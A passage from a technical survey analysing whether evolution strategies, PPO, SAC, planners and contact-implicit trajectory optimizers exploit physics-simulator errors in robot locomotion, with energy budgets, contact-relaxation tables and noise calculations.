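As Salimans and colleagues would expect, evolution found many ways for the planar walker to hop, some with one leg pushing and the other held out for balance, while most PPO runs ended in similar gaits. PPO's gaits for the walker looked more polished and earned more reward. On the humanoid, the two methods performed about equally well, and the gaits included pirouettes, side-skipping, one-legged jumping and jumps driven by the ankles.

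The thesis reports no simulator exploit, but Kammerland and Hjohlman judged their robots by returns and videos, so they could have missed one. The ankle-driven jumps would be the first to check with an energy audit, because contact errors matter most in small, fast movements against the floor. The planar walker's designers deliberately let its legs pass through each other when they flattened the body into two dimensions, so that overlap in the videos is not evidence of an exploit.

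Their evolutionary algorithm carried its best networks over unchanged, and on the harder bodies some of these had only been lucky. The humanoid's returns show brief spikes that the same networks usually failed to repeat in later trials. PPO averages over many episodes, so a single lucky one has less influence on it. If a contact error launches a robot once in a hundred trials, this kind of evolution may briefly rank its network first, but the network will lose that rank when it has to repeat the performance, so only an error that the robot can trigger reliably will shape the final gait.

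### Documented exploits by PPO and SAC

None of these comparisons documents a simulator exploit by PPO or SAC. The researchers mostly compared returns, distances and learning speeds, and a fast gait that exploits an engine error scores well on those measures. Pagliuca and colleagues described the joint-stop jumps while explaining why a reward had failed on the Humanoid. If a jump had earned a high return without a fall, they might have put the score in a table without describing the jump.

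For PPO, the four-legged robot with an arm that Liu and colleagues ran in two simulators comes closer to showing an exploit. It twisted in Isaac Gym, and its feet slid in MuJoCo. But the sliding made the robot worse at standing, so the policy was not exploiting it, and there is no evidence that the twisting raised the return. A mismatch between two simulators, or between a simulator and the real robot, is evidence of an exploit only if removing the error also removes an advantage.

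The stock PyBullet rewards, which were meant for reinforcement learning, penalize joints at their limits. Pagliuca and colleagues added the same penalty to HalfCheetah to get the robot to use all its joints, so the penalty alone doesn't show that the reward designers had seen reinforcement learning algorithms exploit the joint stops.

The evidence on SAC is even more limited. Milano and Nolfi's experiment shows how SAC responds to a bonus, and the walker that Young and Pugeault trained with SAC shows how sensitive its motions are to tiny changes in posture. Neither provides evidence about errors in the physics engine. SAC reuses old experience, which gives it an obvious way to learn from a rare engine error, but this is an inference from how the algorithm works, not an observed case.

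Published returns suggest where to look for exploits. In the earlier version of their paper, Mania and colleagues reported that SAC reached about 11,500 on MuJoCo's HalfCheetah after 10 million steps, a figure they read off a graph by SAC's developers. Random search reached 5,024 in the same number of steps, and TRPO about 1,800. HalfCheetah's return is roughly 1000 times its mean speed, so SAC's policy averaged about 11.5 to 12 m/s. At that speed the body travels about 12 cm between contact checks.

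Random search produced an even stranger result on Walker2D, where its best policy had an average return of 11,389. If the survival bonus is 1 per step, as it is for Hopper, the walker averaged about 10.4 m/s, roughly the average speed of the men's 100 m world record. SAC reached a return of only about 3,500 on the same body after 5 million steps. The random search policy was the best across all the settings that Mania and colleagues tried, so selection accounts for part of the gap.

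Neither speed proves an exploit, since the simulated motors may be very strong for the weight they carry. SAC is the fastest of these optimizers on HalfCheetah, and random search is the fastest on Walker2D. If both gaits depend on errors in the physics engine, the two optimizers don't find those errors equally easily on every body. Running the saved policies with a shorter simulation timestep would show how much of the speed remains.

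## Planners and trajectory optimizers

SAC's fastest HalfCheetah averaged about 12 m/s. Zhang and colleagues automatically tuned the settings of PETS, a planner, and their five best agents cartwheeled at roughly four times that speed. Their average return of about 50,000 corresponds to about 50 m/s, or 180 km/h, for HalfCheetah.

### How the HalfCheetah came to cartwheel

PETS has one group of settings for training the neural networks that predict the next state, such as their learning rate, and another for the planner, such as how many command sequences it samples and how far ahead it plans. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues tuned one group at a time and left the other at values a human expert had chosen.

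The return of 50,000 came from tuning the networks' settings with population-based training. This method runs many agents at once. Every five trials, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes most of the copies' settings. It is a simple evolutionary algorithm, so a planner and an evolutionary search together produced the cartwheel. The best tuned agents earned about ten times the return of agents with the expert's settings.

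Four of the researchers describe the gait in a blog post, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). They write that an agent can discover that a stumble and a flip turn into a successful cartwheel. By chaining cartwheels, it builds up much more speed than it could by running.

A stumble slows an agent at first, so a tuning method that quickly discards weak agents may discard those about to roll. Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant with backtracking, which periodically replaces weak agents with good earlier ones from an archive. When this variant tuned the planner's settings, most agents ended with a return near 10,000. They ran upright and did not learn to roll.

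The researchers credit the backtracking, which replaced agents that fell with agents that ran better. That is plausible, but most agents tuned by random search, which has no backtracking, also ended near 10,000 in the same experiment. Part of the difference may come from which settings the researchers tuned.

The length of the planning horizon also seems to matter. In a separate test with 40 agents, those with a short horizon did well for about ten trials but never learned the gaits with higher returns. A HalfCheetah command lasts 0.05 s, so a horizon of five commands covers a quarter of a second, which probably includes the speed lost in a stumble but not the cartwheel that follows.

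It is hard to say how often the planner finds the gait. Zhang and colleagues stopped plotting a learning curve once a third of the population had crashed the simulator, which would be about 13 agents if the population was 40. But population-based training copies its best agents, along with the data they have collected, so all 13 could descend from one agent that found the gait by chance.

### What the overflow proves

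The story contains an unintended gait, a possible physics error while the body rolls fast, and a numerical overflow at the end. Zhang and colleagues show the gait on video and establish the overflow, which stopped some of their runs. Lambert and colleagues give the approximate wording of MuJoCo's warning, which is that an acceleration is invalid or huge and the simulation is unstable.

The researchers do not establish that a physics error produced the high returns, and they describe the order of events inconsistently. In the main text, they write that the cheetah rolls so fast that the simulator breaks, which means the speed caused the error. In a figure caption, they write that the agents discover a bug that lets forward speed grow without limit, which reverses the order. They report no measurements of energy or contact depth that could show which description is correct.

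A rough energy budget is possible without such measurements. Suppose the body weighs 14 kg, each of its six motors can apply 100 N m, each joint can turn through 1.5 radians, and there is no air resistance. A motor applies a constant torque during each command, so it can do at most 100 × 1.5 = 150 J of work per command. The six motors can therefore supply up to 900 J per command, or 18 kW.

An average speed of 50 m/s needs much less power. If the body accelerated from rest under constant power, it would reach 75 m/s after 50 seconds, with 39 kJ of kinetic energy from its forward motion. That takes about 0.8 kW. Even if the spinning doubled this and every landing lost some more energy, the motors could probably supply enough power, so a return of 50,000 does not prove that the engine added energy.

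The overflow is different because the motors could not have supplied enough energy to cause it. If they worked at their limit for the whole episode and wasted nothing, they would deliver 900 kJ, enough for about 360 m/s, which is far below the largest number a computer can store. So the engine must have computed something wrongly before it overflowed. The error could have lasted for a single step or for most of the episode.

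The error probably began earlier. If the rolling body has a radius of half a metre and rolls without slipping, it turns through 57 degrees in one engine step of 0.01 s at 50 m/s, compared with 11 degrees at 10 m/s. The engine treats the acceleration as constant during each step, although the direction in which a spinning limb pulls on the torso changes by the same angle.

A plot of speed against time within one episode would help distinguish between episodes with the same return. An agent that rolls steadily at 50 m/s could be obeying the physics, at least as far as energy goes. Another agent could roll at 10 m/s for 45 seconds, collect a reward of 9,000, and earn the other 41,000 in the last five seconds. It would have to average 410 m/s in those seconds, which would take more energy than the motors could supply.

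Under the definitions used here, rolling at a moderate speed is a lawful surprise, and the runs that ended in an overflow contain at least a short stretch of false physics. It is still unclear whether the average of 50,000 depends on false physics. An energy audit of one saved episode, or a rerun at a shorter time step, would show whether it does.

### A planner with two simulators

PETS plans in its learned networks, and MuJoCo then decides what actually happens. Errors in the two have different fates.

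Suppose the networks wrongly predict that a certain kick will launch the body forward. The planner chooses the kick, the body falls over in MuJoCo, and the failure becomes training data. After the next round of training, the networks should predict the fall. If the error is instead in MuJoCo's physics, the kick does launch the simulated body, and the networks learn from that success to predict it more accurately. Repeated retraining therefore tends to remove the networks' errors but preserve MuJoCo's.

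This process depends on new data. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) shows what can happen without it. Singh examined the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. A policy can train entirely inside such a network, without a physics engine. Singh trained policies rather than using a planner, but they faced the same problem as a planner whose model is never corrected.

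He rebuilt the network from the published code and trained several versions on the 10,000 recorded time steps that its developers had released. Then he trained one policy in each of three rebuilt networks and ran the policies in a MuJoCo model of the robot. Inside the networks, at most one imagined episode in 512 ended in a fall. In MuJoCo, the policies fell in all 80 episodes.

Singh built the MuJoCo model by hand and tested it by running the developers' own walking policy as a control. The policy fell in only one of 80 episodes, which suggests that the model was not at fault.

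Training rewarded the policies for exploiting errors in the learned model. Their imagined returns were 3.8 to 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the developers' released network. That policy fell in only 10% of its MuJoCo episodes. Choosing among the four policies by imagined return would have selected one that could not walk.

Singh traced the failure largely to the recording, which contains no falls for the networks to learn from. Even when he gave them the true history of a robot that would fall within 0.2 s, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The failed policies' imagined states and commands also lay 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the released network.

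This fits the definition of a simulator exploit, with a neural network as the simulator. The high score depends on the network simulating robots that hardly ever fall, and it disappears when a physics engine replaces the network. The error is much cruder than a gain of a few joules at a joint stop, though, and ordinary physics engines have no equivalent.

A penalty for uncertainty did not reliably help. Singh rebuilt the network with five output heads and lowered the reward wherever the heads disagreed. One policy trained in it stood still, and another fell in every MuJoCo episode. In a later network of this kind, trained on six million time steps, the policy learned to end each imagined episode almost immediately because the penalty outweighed any reward for walking. The penalty was meant as a repair but created a reward loophole, although Singh also found mistakes in how he had trained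 this network.

Accurate short-term predictions did not guarantee a working policy either. Singh fine-tuned the released network on data from his MuJoCo model and tested 18 versions. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed to walk. Running a trusted walking policy inside each network better predicted which networks would produce policies that walked. All the networks were derived from one original, so this result may not hold for others.

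Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in PETS. The networks of the worst HalfCheetah agents fitted those agents' recent data better than the best agents' networks fitted theirs, because the worst agents kept falling over in much the same way, which is easy to predict. The worst agents' networks did much worse on data from other agents.

### Planning inside the engine

A planner can avoid the second simulator by using the physics engine itself to predict what each command sequence will do. *Tuning-Free Contact-Implicit Trajectory Optimization* (Önol, Corcodel and colleagues, 2020) mentions an early example by Tassa, Erez and Todorov from 2012. Their method combined softened contacts with iLQR, which repeatedly approximates the physics around the current plan with linear equations and improves the commands. It ran in nearly real time.

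The clearest evidence about locomotion comes from Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*. They improved the sampling method that PETS uses and tested it with MuJoCo as the planner's model, so that errors in a learned model could not distort the comparison. They changed the standard HalfCheetah task by heavily penalizing large torso angles, to prevent a rolling motion "commonly found by strong optimization schemes".

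HalfCheetah also rolls when the planner uses the physics engine itself, so the gait doesn't require an error in a learned model. Either rolling is physically valid and beats running, or it exploits an error in MuJoCo. The remark by Pinneri and colleagues doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because they treat rolling as unwanted behaviour and give no speeds, number of runs or report of an overflow. They also banned rolling in advance, so their results don't show how fast their planner would have rolled.

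In principle, planning inside the engine is the best way to exploit an error that needs exact timing. MuJoCo is deterministic, so a planner that copies its full state can predict exactly what the simulator will do. If a landing gains energy only at a certain fraction of a time step, the planner can detect the gain before executing the landing. A learned network would probably not capture timing that precisely.

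Details of the planner can weaken or strengthen this advantage. The usual version of the sampling method executes the average of its best command sequences, and it has never simulated that average. Averaging would tend to spoil precise timing. Pinneri and colleagues instead execute the start of the best simulated sequence, which would preserve the timing.

They also replace independent random commands with commands that change slowly. The strength of the randomness at frequency f is proportional to

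1 / f^β

With β = 0, all frequencies are equally strong. With β = 2, an oscillation at 10 Hz has 1% of the power of one at 1 Hz. HalfCheetah receives 20 commands per second, so its commands can oscillate at 10 Hz at most. A planner with a high β will rarely try rapid twitching like that which Sims's swimmers used to gain energy. Pinneri and colleagues chose slowly changing commands because they make the planner explore more widely, and any protection against exploits is a side effect.

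*Predictive Sampling* (Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, 2022) presents MuJoCo MPC, a free program that plans inside MuJoCo while the user watches. Its simplest planner adds random changes to the current plan, simulates each version and keeps the best. It was surprisingly competitive with two other planners that use derivatives.

Three features of this program should make exploits less likely. The simpler planners describe the commands by a few points joined by a smooth curve, which suppresses fast twitching. The simulation keeps running while the planner works, so the body has moved slightly by the time a new plan arrives. The program penalizes a motion by how far it is from a target, and the lowest possible penalty is zero, so a robot that has to run at 2 m/s gains nothing from running at 50. A planner can still use a simulator error to reach the target with less effort.

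Newer software does this kind of planning on graphics processors. One example is Hydrax, a 2024 package that is built on a version of MuJoCo and cited in *Do My Samples Help?* (2026). Faster hardware lets a planner compare more candidates for every command, which creates more chances of hitting an error in the physics engine.

Unlike a trained policy, a planner can also be tested by having it predict with an engine step of 0.01 s while its commands run in a copy of the engine with a step of 0.002 s. The planner still reacts to the body's true state, so small differences do not accumulate as they would if recorded commands were replayed. If a rolling HalfCheetah slows down much more than an upright one in this test, the planner was exploiting errors caused by the longer step. There seems to be no published test of this kind on HalfCheetah.

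### Contact as a condition for the solver to meet

All the planners above choose motor commands and let a simulator compute the motion, an approach Howell and colleagues call a shooting method. Direct methods also treat the positions and speeds as unknowns, and require the solver to find values that satisfy the equations of motion. The trajectory may be physically impossible while the solver is working, which is useful because the solver can start from the desired final posture before it has found a way to reach it.

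Contact is the hardest part of the problem. Contact-implicit optimization imposes the complementarity condition (φ ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0 and φ · λ = 0) on each foot's gap φ and contact force λ. The zero product causes trouble for a solver that follows gradients. When the foot is in the air, λ has to be zero, and a small change in the foot's position leaves it at zero. The solver gets no hint that touching the floor would help. A common remedy is to allow a small positive product:

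φ · λ ≤ s

If s is 0.01 N m, a foot 1 cm above the floor may receive a force of 0.01 N m / 0.01 m = 1 N. The allowed force increases as the foot gets closer to the floor.

| Allowed product s (N m) | Force allowed at 1 cm | Force allowed at 1 mm | Gap at which 50 N is allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 N | 100 N | 2 mm |
| 0.01 | 1 N | 10 N | 0.2 mm |
| 0.001 | 0.1 N | 1 N | 0.02 mm |

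A 5 kg robot weighs about 50 N. With s = 0.01, it could hover 0.2 mm above the floor, a gap too small to see in a video. Hovering does little harm, because a real floor would supply the same upward force. The 1 N force at 1 cm is more useful to a gait. If friction can be as large as the contact force, a foot swinging forward at that height can also push the body forward with 1 N, which adds 0.2 m/s to the robot's speed every second.

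Usually the solver chooses s itself, and the objective penalizes it. *A Comparative Analysis of Contact Models in Trajectory Optimization for Manipulation* (Önol, Long and Padır, 2018) did this for a robot arm that had to push a box 25 cm across a table. The penalty was 1000 · s² at each of 20 instants, plus 10,000 · e² for the box's final position error e, measured as a fraction of the starting distance. Using s = 0.01 at all 20 instants adds 2 to the penalty, as much as missing the target by 1.4% of the distance. The solver should therefore use non-physical force whenever this reduces the error penalty by more than it increases the penalty on s.

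### Virtual forces and how a solver gives them up

Another approach adds a virtual force that depends smoothly on the gap:

λ = k · exp(−α · φ)

Here k sets the strength of the force and α sets how quickly it fades with distance. In the 2018 comparison, Önol and colleagues used k = 100 and α = 50 after careful tuning. The force is then 100 N at contact, 61 N at a gap of 1 cm and still 0.7 N at 10 cm. They also tested a version in which the solver chooses k at every instant, with a penalty on the force used.

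All three methods used MuJoCo to compute the motion and added the virtual, non-physical force to MuJoCo's own contacts. They are exceptions, since contact-implicit methods often work without a physics engine. A plan from a method that uses an engine can contain the engine's errors as well as leftover virtual force.

The table shows the results for the shortest and longest starting distances between the arm and the box. The impulse is the total non-physical force multiplied by the time it acted. An impulse of 2 N s would bring a 1 kg box to 2 m/s on a frictionless surface.

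| Contact model | Impulse, 11 cm start | Final error, 11 cm start | Impulse, 30 cm start | Final error, 30 cm start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| relaxed complementarity | 0.11 N s | 10.5 cm | 0.04 N s | 19.2 cm |
| fixed virtual force | 2.04 N s | 2.9 cm | 0.04 N s | 19.1 cm |
| variable virtual force | 1.21 N s | 1.9 cm | 0.0001 N s | 8.4 cm |

At the short distance, the two methods with a lot of virtual force placed the box far more accurately than the one with little. In one motion found with the fixed force, the box started to slide after 0.385 s although the arm had not touched it. At the long distance, the variable method had almost no virtual force left and still did best. So the final motion can depend on virtual force, or the force can help the search find a motion that uses almost none.

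The 2020 method by Önol and colleagues tries to make it disappear every time. The virtual forces act directly on whatever has no motor of its own, such as a box or the torso of a walking robot. The robot starts at rest, and the search begins with strong virtual forces. In the researchers' simplest example, a one-joint pusher, the first solution moves the object mostly by virtual force. A loop then makes the forces expensive:

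1. The solver finds a motion with a low price on virtual stiffness, 0.1 per unit.
2. If the motion reaches the goal, the price rises by 1.5, to 1.6 and then to 3.1.
3. If the motion misses the goal, the loop rejects it and takes back half of the last increase. A failure at 3.1 would lower the price to 2.35.
4. Wherever some virtual force remains, an extra controller pulls the robot's limb towards that spot, so that a real contact can take over. A further search then reduces the remaining stiffness as far as the task allows.
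5. The loop stops when the largest virtual stiffness is at most 0.1 N/m and the motion still reaches the goal.

The form of the penalty on virtual stiffness determines whether the solver can eliminate it entirely. Suppose a small stiffness k improves the rest of the objective by b · k. With a quadratic penalty ω · k², the best choice is k = b / (2ω), which shrinks as ω rises but never reaches zero, because the penalty is negligible relative to the benefit when k is small enough. With a linear penalty ω · k, the best choice is exactly zero once ω exceeds b. The 2020 method uses a linear penalty, whereas the 1000 · s² penalty in the earlier comparison is quadratic.

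The researchers tested the loop on arms and mobile robots that pushed boxes, and on a planar, humanoid-like robot that moved through a row of fixed bricks. The virtual stiffness went to zero in every task. For the humanoid this took 5.2 rounds on average.

The humanoid test is weak evidence about walking. There was no gravity, so virtual forces never had to support the robot's weight, and the robot used only its arms. A motion also counted as successful if it covered 70% of the distance. On a body that has to stay upright, keeping a little virtual force would help the solver much more, and b would be larger.

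Removing the virtual forces did not make every motion believable. With MuJoCo's default friction coefficient of 1, the mobile robot relied heavily on friction to push the box diagonally, which the researchers thought unrealistic. When they lowered the coefficient to 0.1, the robot pushed mainly with direct pressure. The first motion was not an exploit, because a high friction setting is not an engine error, but it shows that the solver used the next easiest source of force once the virtual forces were gone.

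Natarajan, Johnston and colleagues (2022), in *Long Horizon Planning through Contact using Discrete Search and Continuous Optimization*, also add virtual friction so that the solver can move from a sticking contact to a sliding one. They planned motions for a robot arm that braces against its surroundings while carrying a heavy load, and also ran the method on a physical arm. They write that the optimizer can exploit these forces, which they consider an advantage.

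### Errors between the points

A direct method checks the law of motion only at a limited number of instants. Two kinds of error can hide there.

One is a defect, a mismatch between the state that the physics predicts for the next instant and the state that the solver has written down. Solvers accept small defects, because they stop when every condition holds to within a tolerance. A defect in velocity acts like a force that nobody has listed. If the velocity jumps by δ at every instant, and the instants are h apart, the hidden force on a mass m is

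F = m · δ / h

With a tolerance of δ = 0.01 m/s on the velocity defects and a time step of h = 0.01 s, the defects can add an acceleration of 1 m/s². If they all point upwards, they support about a tenth of the robot's weight, and minimizing effort favors solutions in which they do. A tolerance of 0.0001 m/s would reduce that support to about a thousandth.

Contact makes small mismatches more serious. Howell and colleagues give the example of a box lying on a table, which is physically correct until the box is moved a few micrometres above or into the surface. On a table with a stiffness of a million newtons per metre, sinking the box by 5 micrometres raises the contact force from zero to 5 N. They therefore see an advantage in shooting methods, whose motions always come from the simulator.

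The other error lies between the instants. A solver that demands φ ≥ 0 at each instant does not look at the path from one to the next. Suppose a foot is exactly on the floor at two neighbouring instants and has a constant upward acceleration a in between. It then dips below the floor by

a · h² / 8

For a = 20 m/s² and instants 0.1 s apart, the dip is 2.5 cm. A foot swinging at 5 m/s covers half a metre in 0.1 s, so it could also pass through a 20 cm step that lies between two instants. Physics engines miss collisions for the same reason, but they typically check every few milliseconds, while a solver may use instants ten times as far apart.

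In their 2020 method, Önol and colleagues prevent defects from accumulating by discarding the new states the solver proposes and running MuJoCo with the new commands. The resulting motion has no defects, because MuJoCo computes each state from the one before. However, the motion inherits MuJoCo's errors, and the solver's gradients pass through MuJoCo's contacts, where stiffness can make them inaccurate.

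### Is a deliberate error an exploit?

Sims did not know about the bug that let his creatures jump, whereas engineers who add virtual forces do so deliberately. Beker and colleagues distinguish "physics for prediction", which should be as accurate as possible, from "physics for inference", which misrepresents contact on purpose so that an optimizer can find a solution. On this view, a force at a distance is an intended aid to the optimizer, and it would be odd to call the solver's use of it an exploit.

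That argument holds only for the search, not for its result. Nobody offers the early solutions as a way for a robot to move, so the virtual forces in them mislead no one. But if a finished motion still reaches its goal only because of a leftover force, its score depends on false physics and would vanish under correct physics. This is enough to meet the definition of an exploit, whether or not the designer knew about the error, and a robot that follows the plan will fail.

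For example, the designers deliberately added the virtual force that slid the box before the arm touched it, but the plan still could not have moved a real box that way. To test a finished plan, one can replay it with the virtual forces switched off, in segments if the motion is long. If the result stays about the same, the forces helped the optimizer find the plan, but the plan does not depend on them.

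Computer animation is the one exception. Some contact-implicit methods come from that field, and Önol and colleagues note in the 2018 comparison that physical realism matters less there than in robotics. If an animator accepts a small invisible force that holds a character up, the motion is not an exploit, because the force is part of the world the animator has described. The same motion becomes an exploit when someone presents it as a plan for a robot.

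Deliberate errors should be counted separately when judging whether all optimizers find the same flaws. A solver that uses a virtual force has not found a flaw, because its designers supplied the force and gave it a gradient for the solver to follow. Such cases show that an optimizer will use non-physical help when the penalty is small, but they don't show that a contact-implicit solver would also find the corner bug, the joint stops or whatever made HalfCheetah overflow. Showing that would require contact-implicit solutions that contain no virtual force and still move faster in an engine than a correct simulation allows. None of the studies described here reports such a solution.

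## Predicting which optimizer will find a flaw, and testing the prediction

In principle, every optimizer should end up exploiting the same flaw, because they all search for the motion with the highest score. If a physics-engine error makes one motion score higher than any correct motion could, that motion is the best solution for an evolutionary algorithm, PPO and a planner alike.

The argument assumes that every optimizer can reach the flaw. It also assumes that they all maximise the same quantity, which isn't quite true. ES maximises the average score of many slightly different policies, SAC adds a bonus for random actions, and a planner counts rewards only as far ahead as it plans. A motion that is best by one of these measures can therefore be poor by another.

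### Getting to the flaw

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a case in which reachability decided whether the optimizer found a planted flaw, although the flaw was in the reward and not in the physics. A robot arm had to reach a target whose position varied between episodes. The researchers added a reward of 50 for keeping the arm's tip inside a small, fixed region for 15 consecutive steps, which random movements almost never do. TD3 typically discovered the bonus only when the target happened to lie inside the region, because the ordinary task then led the arm there.

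A flaw should therefore be easier to find if the optimizer is likely to encounter it while learning a good ordinary gait. Almost any walking robot will hit its joint stops while it learns, but few will strike two corners together at the angle needed to exploit a flaw.

Finding some flaws also requires competence at the task. In *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022), researchers planted two artificial bugs in CartPole, a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart. A random agent rarely hit either bug, partly because it lost so quickly. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent hit at least one in a median of 706 out of 1,000 episodes, and an agent designed for testing did so in 984. By the same logic, a robot that falls after two steps will never trigger an error that appears only at running speed.

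When the body is fixed, an optimizer can exploit only the flaws that body can trigger. If the engine adds energy only to limbs much lighter than Hopper's, no controller for Hopper will exploit that error, however long the search runs.

### What noise does to a narrow exploit

Suppose a gait depends on a single parameter of the policy. An ordinary gait scores 10 over a wide range of values. An exploit scores 100 if the parameter is within 0.01 of one particular value, and around that narrow window the robot falls and scores 0. If an optimizer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, centred on the exploit, the average score is

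100 · [2Φ(0.01/σ) − 1]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the exploit needs ten parameters to be equally precise, the bracket is raised to the tenth power.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average score, one precise parameter | Average score, ten precise parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 8 | practically 0 |
| 0.02 | 38 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 68 | 2 |
| 0.00224 | 100 | 100 |

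An optimizer that maximises the average will settle on the ordinary gait when the exploit averages less than 10. This happens when σ is above about 0.08 with one precise parameter, or above about 0.008 with ten.

Wide noise makes a narrow exploit easier to find, although it also makes the exploit look worthless on average. Suppose the search is centred 0.1 away from the exploit and tries 40 variations. With σ = 0.1, there is an 86% chance that at least one variation lands on the exploit. With σ = 0.01, the exploit is at least nine standard deviations away, so the search will practically never land on it.

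An algorithm that keeps its best individuals can avoid this trade-off. Sims's algorithm let the best fifth of the creatures survive, so it could have kept an exploit that only one creature found by chance. Most of that creature's offspring would lose the exploit, but the parent would survive as long as it scored well each time.

### Does ES really favour robust solutions?

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, tested both effects on artificial problems with two parameters. In one, the score rose along a path that steadily narrowed. ES with σ = 0.12 stopped partway but got further with smaller values of σ. A conventional gradient method, which measured the slope with tiny changes, followed the path to the end. In another, a strip with a score of zero separated the starting point from higher scores. ES crossed it with σ =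 0.18, but neither ES with a small σ nor the gradient method could.

They then compared ten Humanoid policies each from ES, a genetic algorithm and TRPO in MuJoCo, all with an average return of about 6,000. The researchers made 1,000 altered versions of each policy by adding random noise to its roughly 167,000 parameters, and measured how much of the original return the median version retained. ES policies retained significantly more than the others when the noise had σ = 0.02, the value used in ES training. The genetic algorithm needed much smaller mutations, with σ = 0.00224, because larger ones destabilised its search.

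This supports the claim that ES favours gaits that tolerate parameter noise. Lehman and colleagues leave open whether such gaits also tolerate changes to the physics, and they didn't check any of the gaits for simulator exploits.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) only seems to contradict them when it argues that the ES gradient approaches a finite-difference gradient as the number of samples grows. Its proof compares two estimates that use the same random perturbations, but only one estimate subtracts the unperturbed policy's score. More samples make that subtraction irrelevant but do not shrink the perturbations, and their size determines whether a narrow exploit survives the averaging.

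If this account is right, the joint-stop jump of the PyBullet Humanoid must have tolerated a fair amount of parameter noise, since ES kept it. Anyone with the saved policies could check this by adding noise to their parameters.

### Noise in the actions

The random actions of PPO and SAC can also spoil a precise exploit. Suppose an exploit needs one motor to receive five successive commands, each within 0.1 of a particular value. If the policy's actions are centered on exactly the right values, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves a 15% chance of success. The chance falls to 0.1% with a standard deviation of 0.3, and to about three in a million with a standard deviation of 1. The action noise that Pagliuca and colleagues used with ES had a standard deviation of only 0.01, which would hardly ever spoil the sequence.

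Training can reduce PPO's noise, so PPO could refine a precise exploit late in training if it had already found a rough version that worked under heavier noise. In common implementations, PPO uses the same noise level for every posture, so it would have to reduce the noise across the whole gait. SAC's policy network usually sets the noise separately for each state, so SAC could act precisely for a few commands and randomly the rest of the time, losing only a little of its bonus for randomness.

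Exploits that rely on large forces should be less sensitive to action noise than those that require precision. If a motor's limit is 1 and the policy outputs 3, noise with a standard deviation of 1 leaves the motor at full power 98% of the time. The joint-stop jump needs a hard push and then a reversal, so PPO might well find it. An exploit that depends on landing at the right fraction of a time step would be much harder for PPO to find.

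### When the engine's gradients mislead

Some engines can calculate how a small change in the commands would change the outcome. Trajectory optimizers often use these derivatives, as do some newer methods for training policies, but PPO, SAC and ES don't.

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) explains why derivatives can fail at contacts. Suppose a throw scores 1 if the ball clears a wall and 0 otherwise. A slightly harder throw usually doesn't change the score, so the derivative is zero for almost every throw. Averaging the derivatives over many noisy throws also gives zero, so a method that relies on this average won't learn to throw harder, even though harder throws are more likely to clear the wall. A method that compares the scores of sampled throws can detect this trend.

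Replacing the sudden jump in the score with a steep slope doesn't necessarily help. In a simple example from Suh and colleagues, the derivative is 1/β with probability β and 0 otherwise, so its true average is always 1. If β is 0.001, a batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of containing only zeros. The estimate is then 0, and it looks reliable because the samples are identical. The researchers call this empirical bias.

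In the experiments, the two kinds of gradient sometimes led to different solutions. One task was to transfer as much angular momentum as possible from a ball to a pivoting bar. The derivative-based method moved the ball's path so far towards the bar's edge that the ball missed, and the method never recovered. The sampling method stopped at a safer solution. In a pushing task, derivatives worked better when the contact spring had a stiffness of 10, and sampling worked better at 1,000.

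*Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments and confirmed that empirical bias causes failures. It then tested Hopper with 50 times the usual contact stiffness and Ant with 10 times. In these tests, the main problem was that the derivatives varied wildly between samples, not that they were misleadingly consistent. Mixing the two kinds of gradient, with more weight on whichever varied less, worked well on both bodies. So the failures on the simple tasks don't prove that gradient-based methods will miss flaws in locomotion. But a collision bug that appears only in an exact pose resembles the wall, because a small change in the motion usually doesn't reveal that the bug is nearby.

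Gradients can also lead an optimizer towards an error. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, show this with a point that falls at constant speed and bounces perfectly. With a speed of 1 m/s and no gravity, the correct height at time T is T − q₀, where q₀ is the starting height. Starting higher means finishing lower. If the engine reverses the point's motion after n steps out of N, it calculates

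q(N) = q₀ − n·h + (N − n)·h = q₀ + (N − 2n)·h

A small change in q₀ usually leaves n unchanged, so the derivative is +1 instead of −1. The final height jumps in the correct direction only when the change is large enough to move the collision to another time step. A shorter time step makes these jumps smaller and more frequent, but the derivative between them still has the wrong sign.

With a time step of 0.01 s, the calculated final height rises 1 cm as the starting height rises 1 cm, then drops 2 cm. A gradient method maximising the final height will move to the nearest edge, where the collision falls at the most favourable moment within the time step. Sampling with noise of several centimetres would blur these edges and show the correct downward trend. Gradient methods may therefore miss a large flaw on the far side of a jump but still converge on a tiny timing error.

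MuJoCo's contacts behave like springs and take time to reverse an object's velocity, so shorter time steps improve the simulator's derivatives. But at the default step of 0.002 s, Paulus and colleagues found that the derivatives fluctuated widely for objects that bounced off a stiff surface.

### When smoothing creates the flaw

To make derivatives more useful, some simulators smooth the contacts. *Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation* (2024) multiplies the contact force by

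1 / (1 + exp(−κd))

where d is the penetration depth, negative while there is a gap, and κ sets how abruptly the force appears. With κ = 1,000 per metre, a foot 1 mm above the ground gets a factor of 27%. With κ = 10,000, it gets less than 0.01%.

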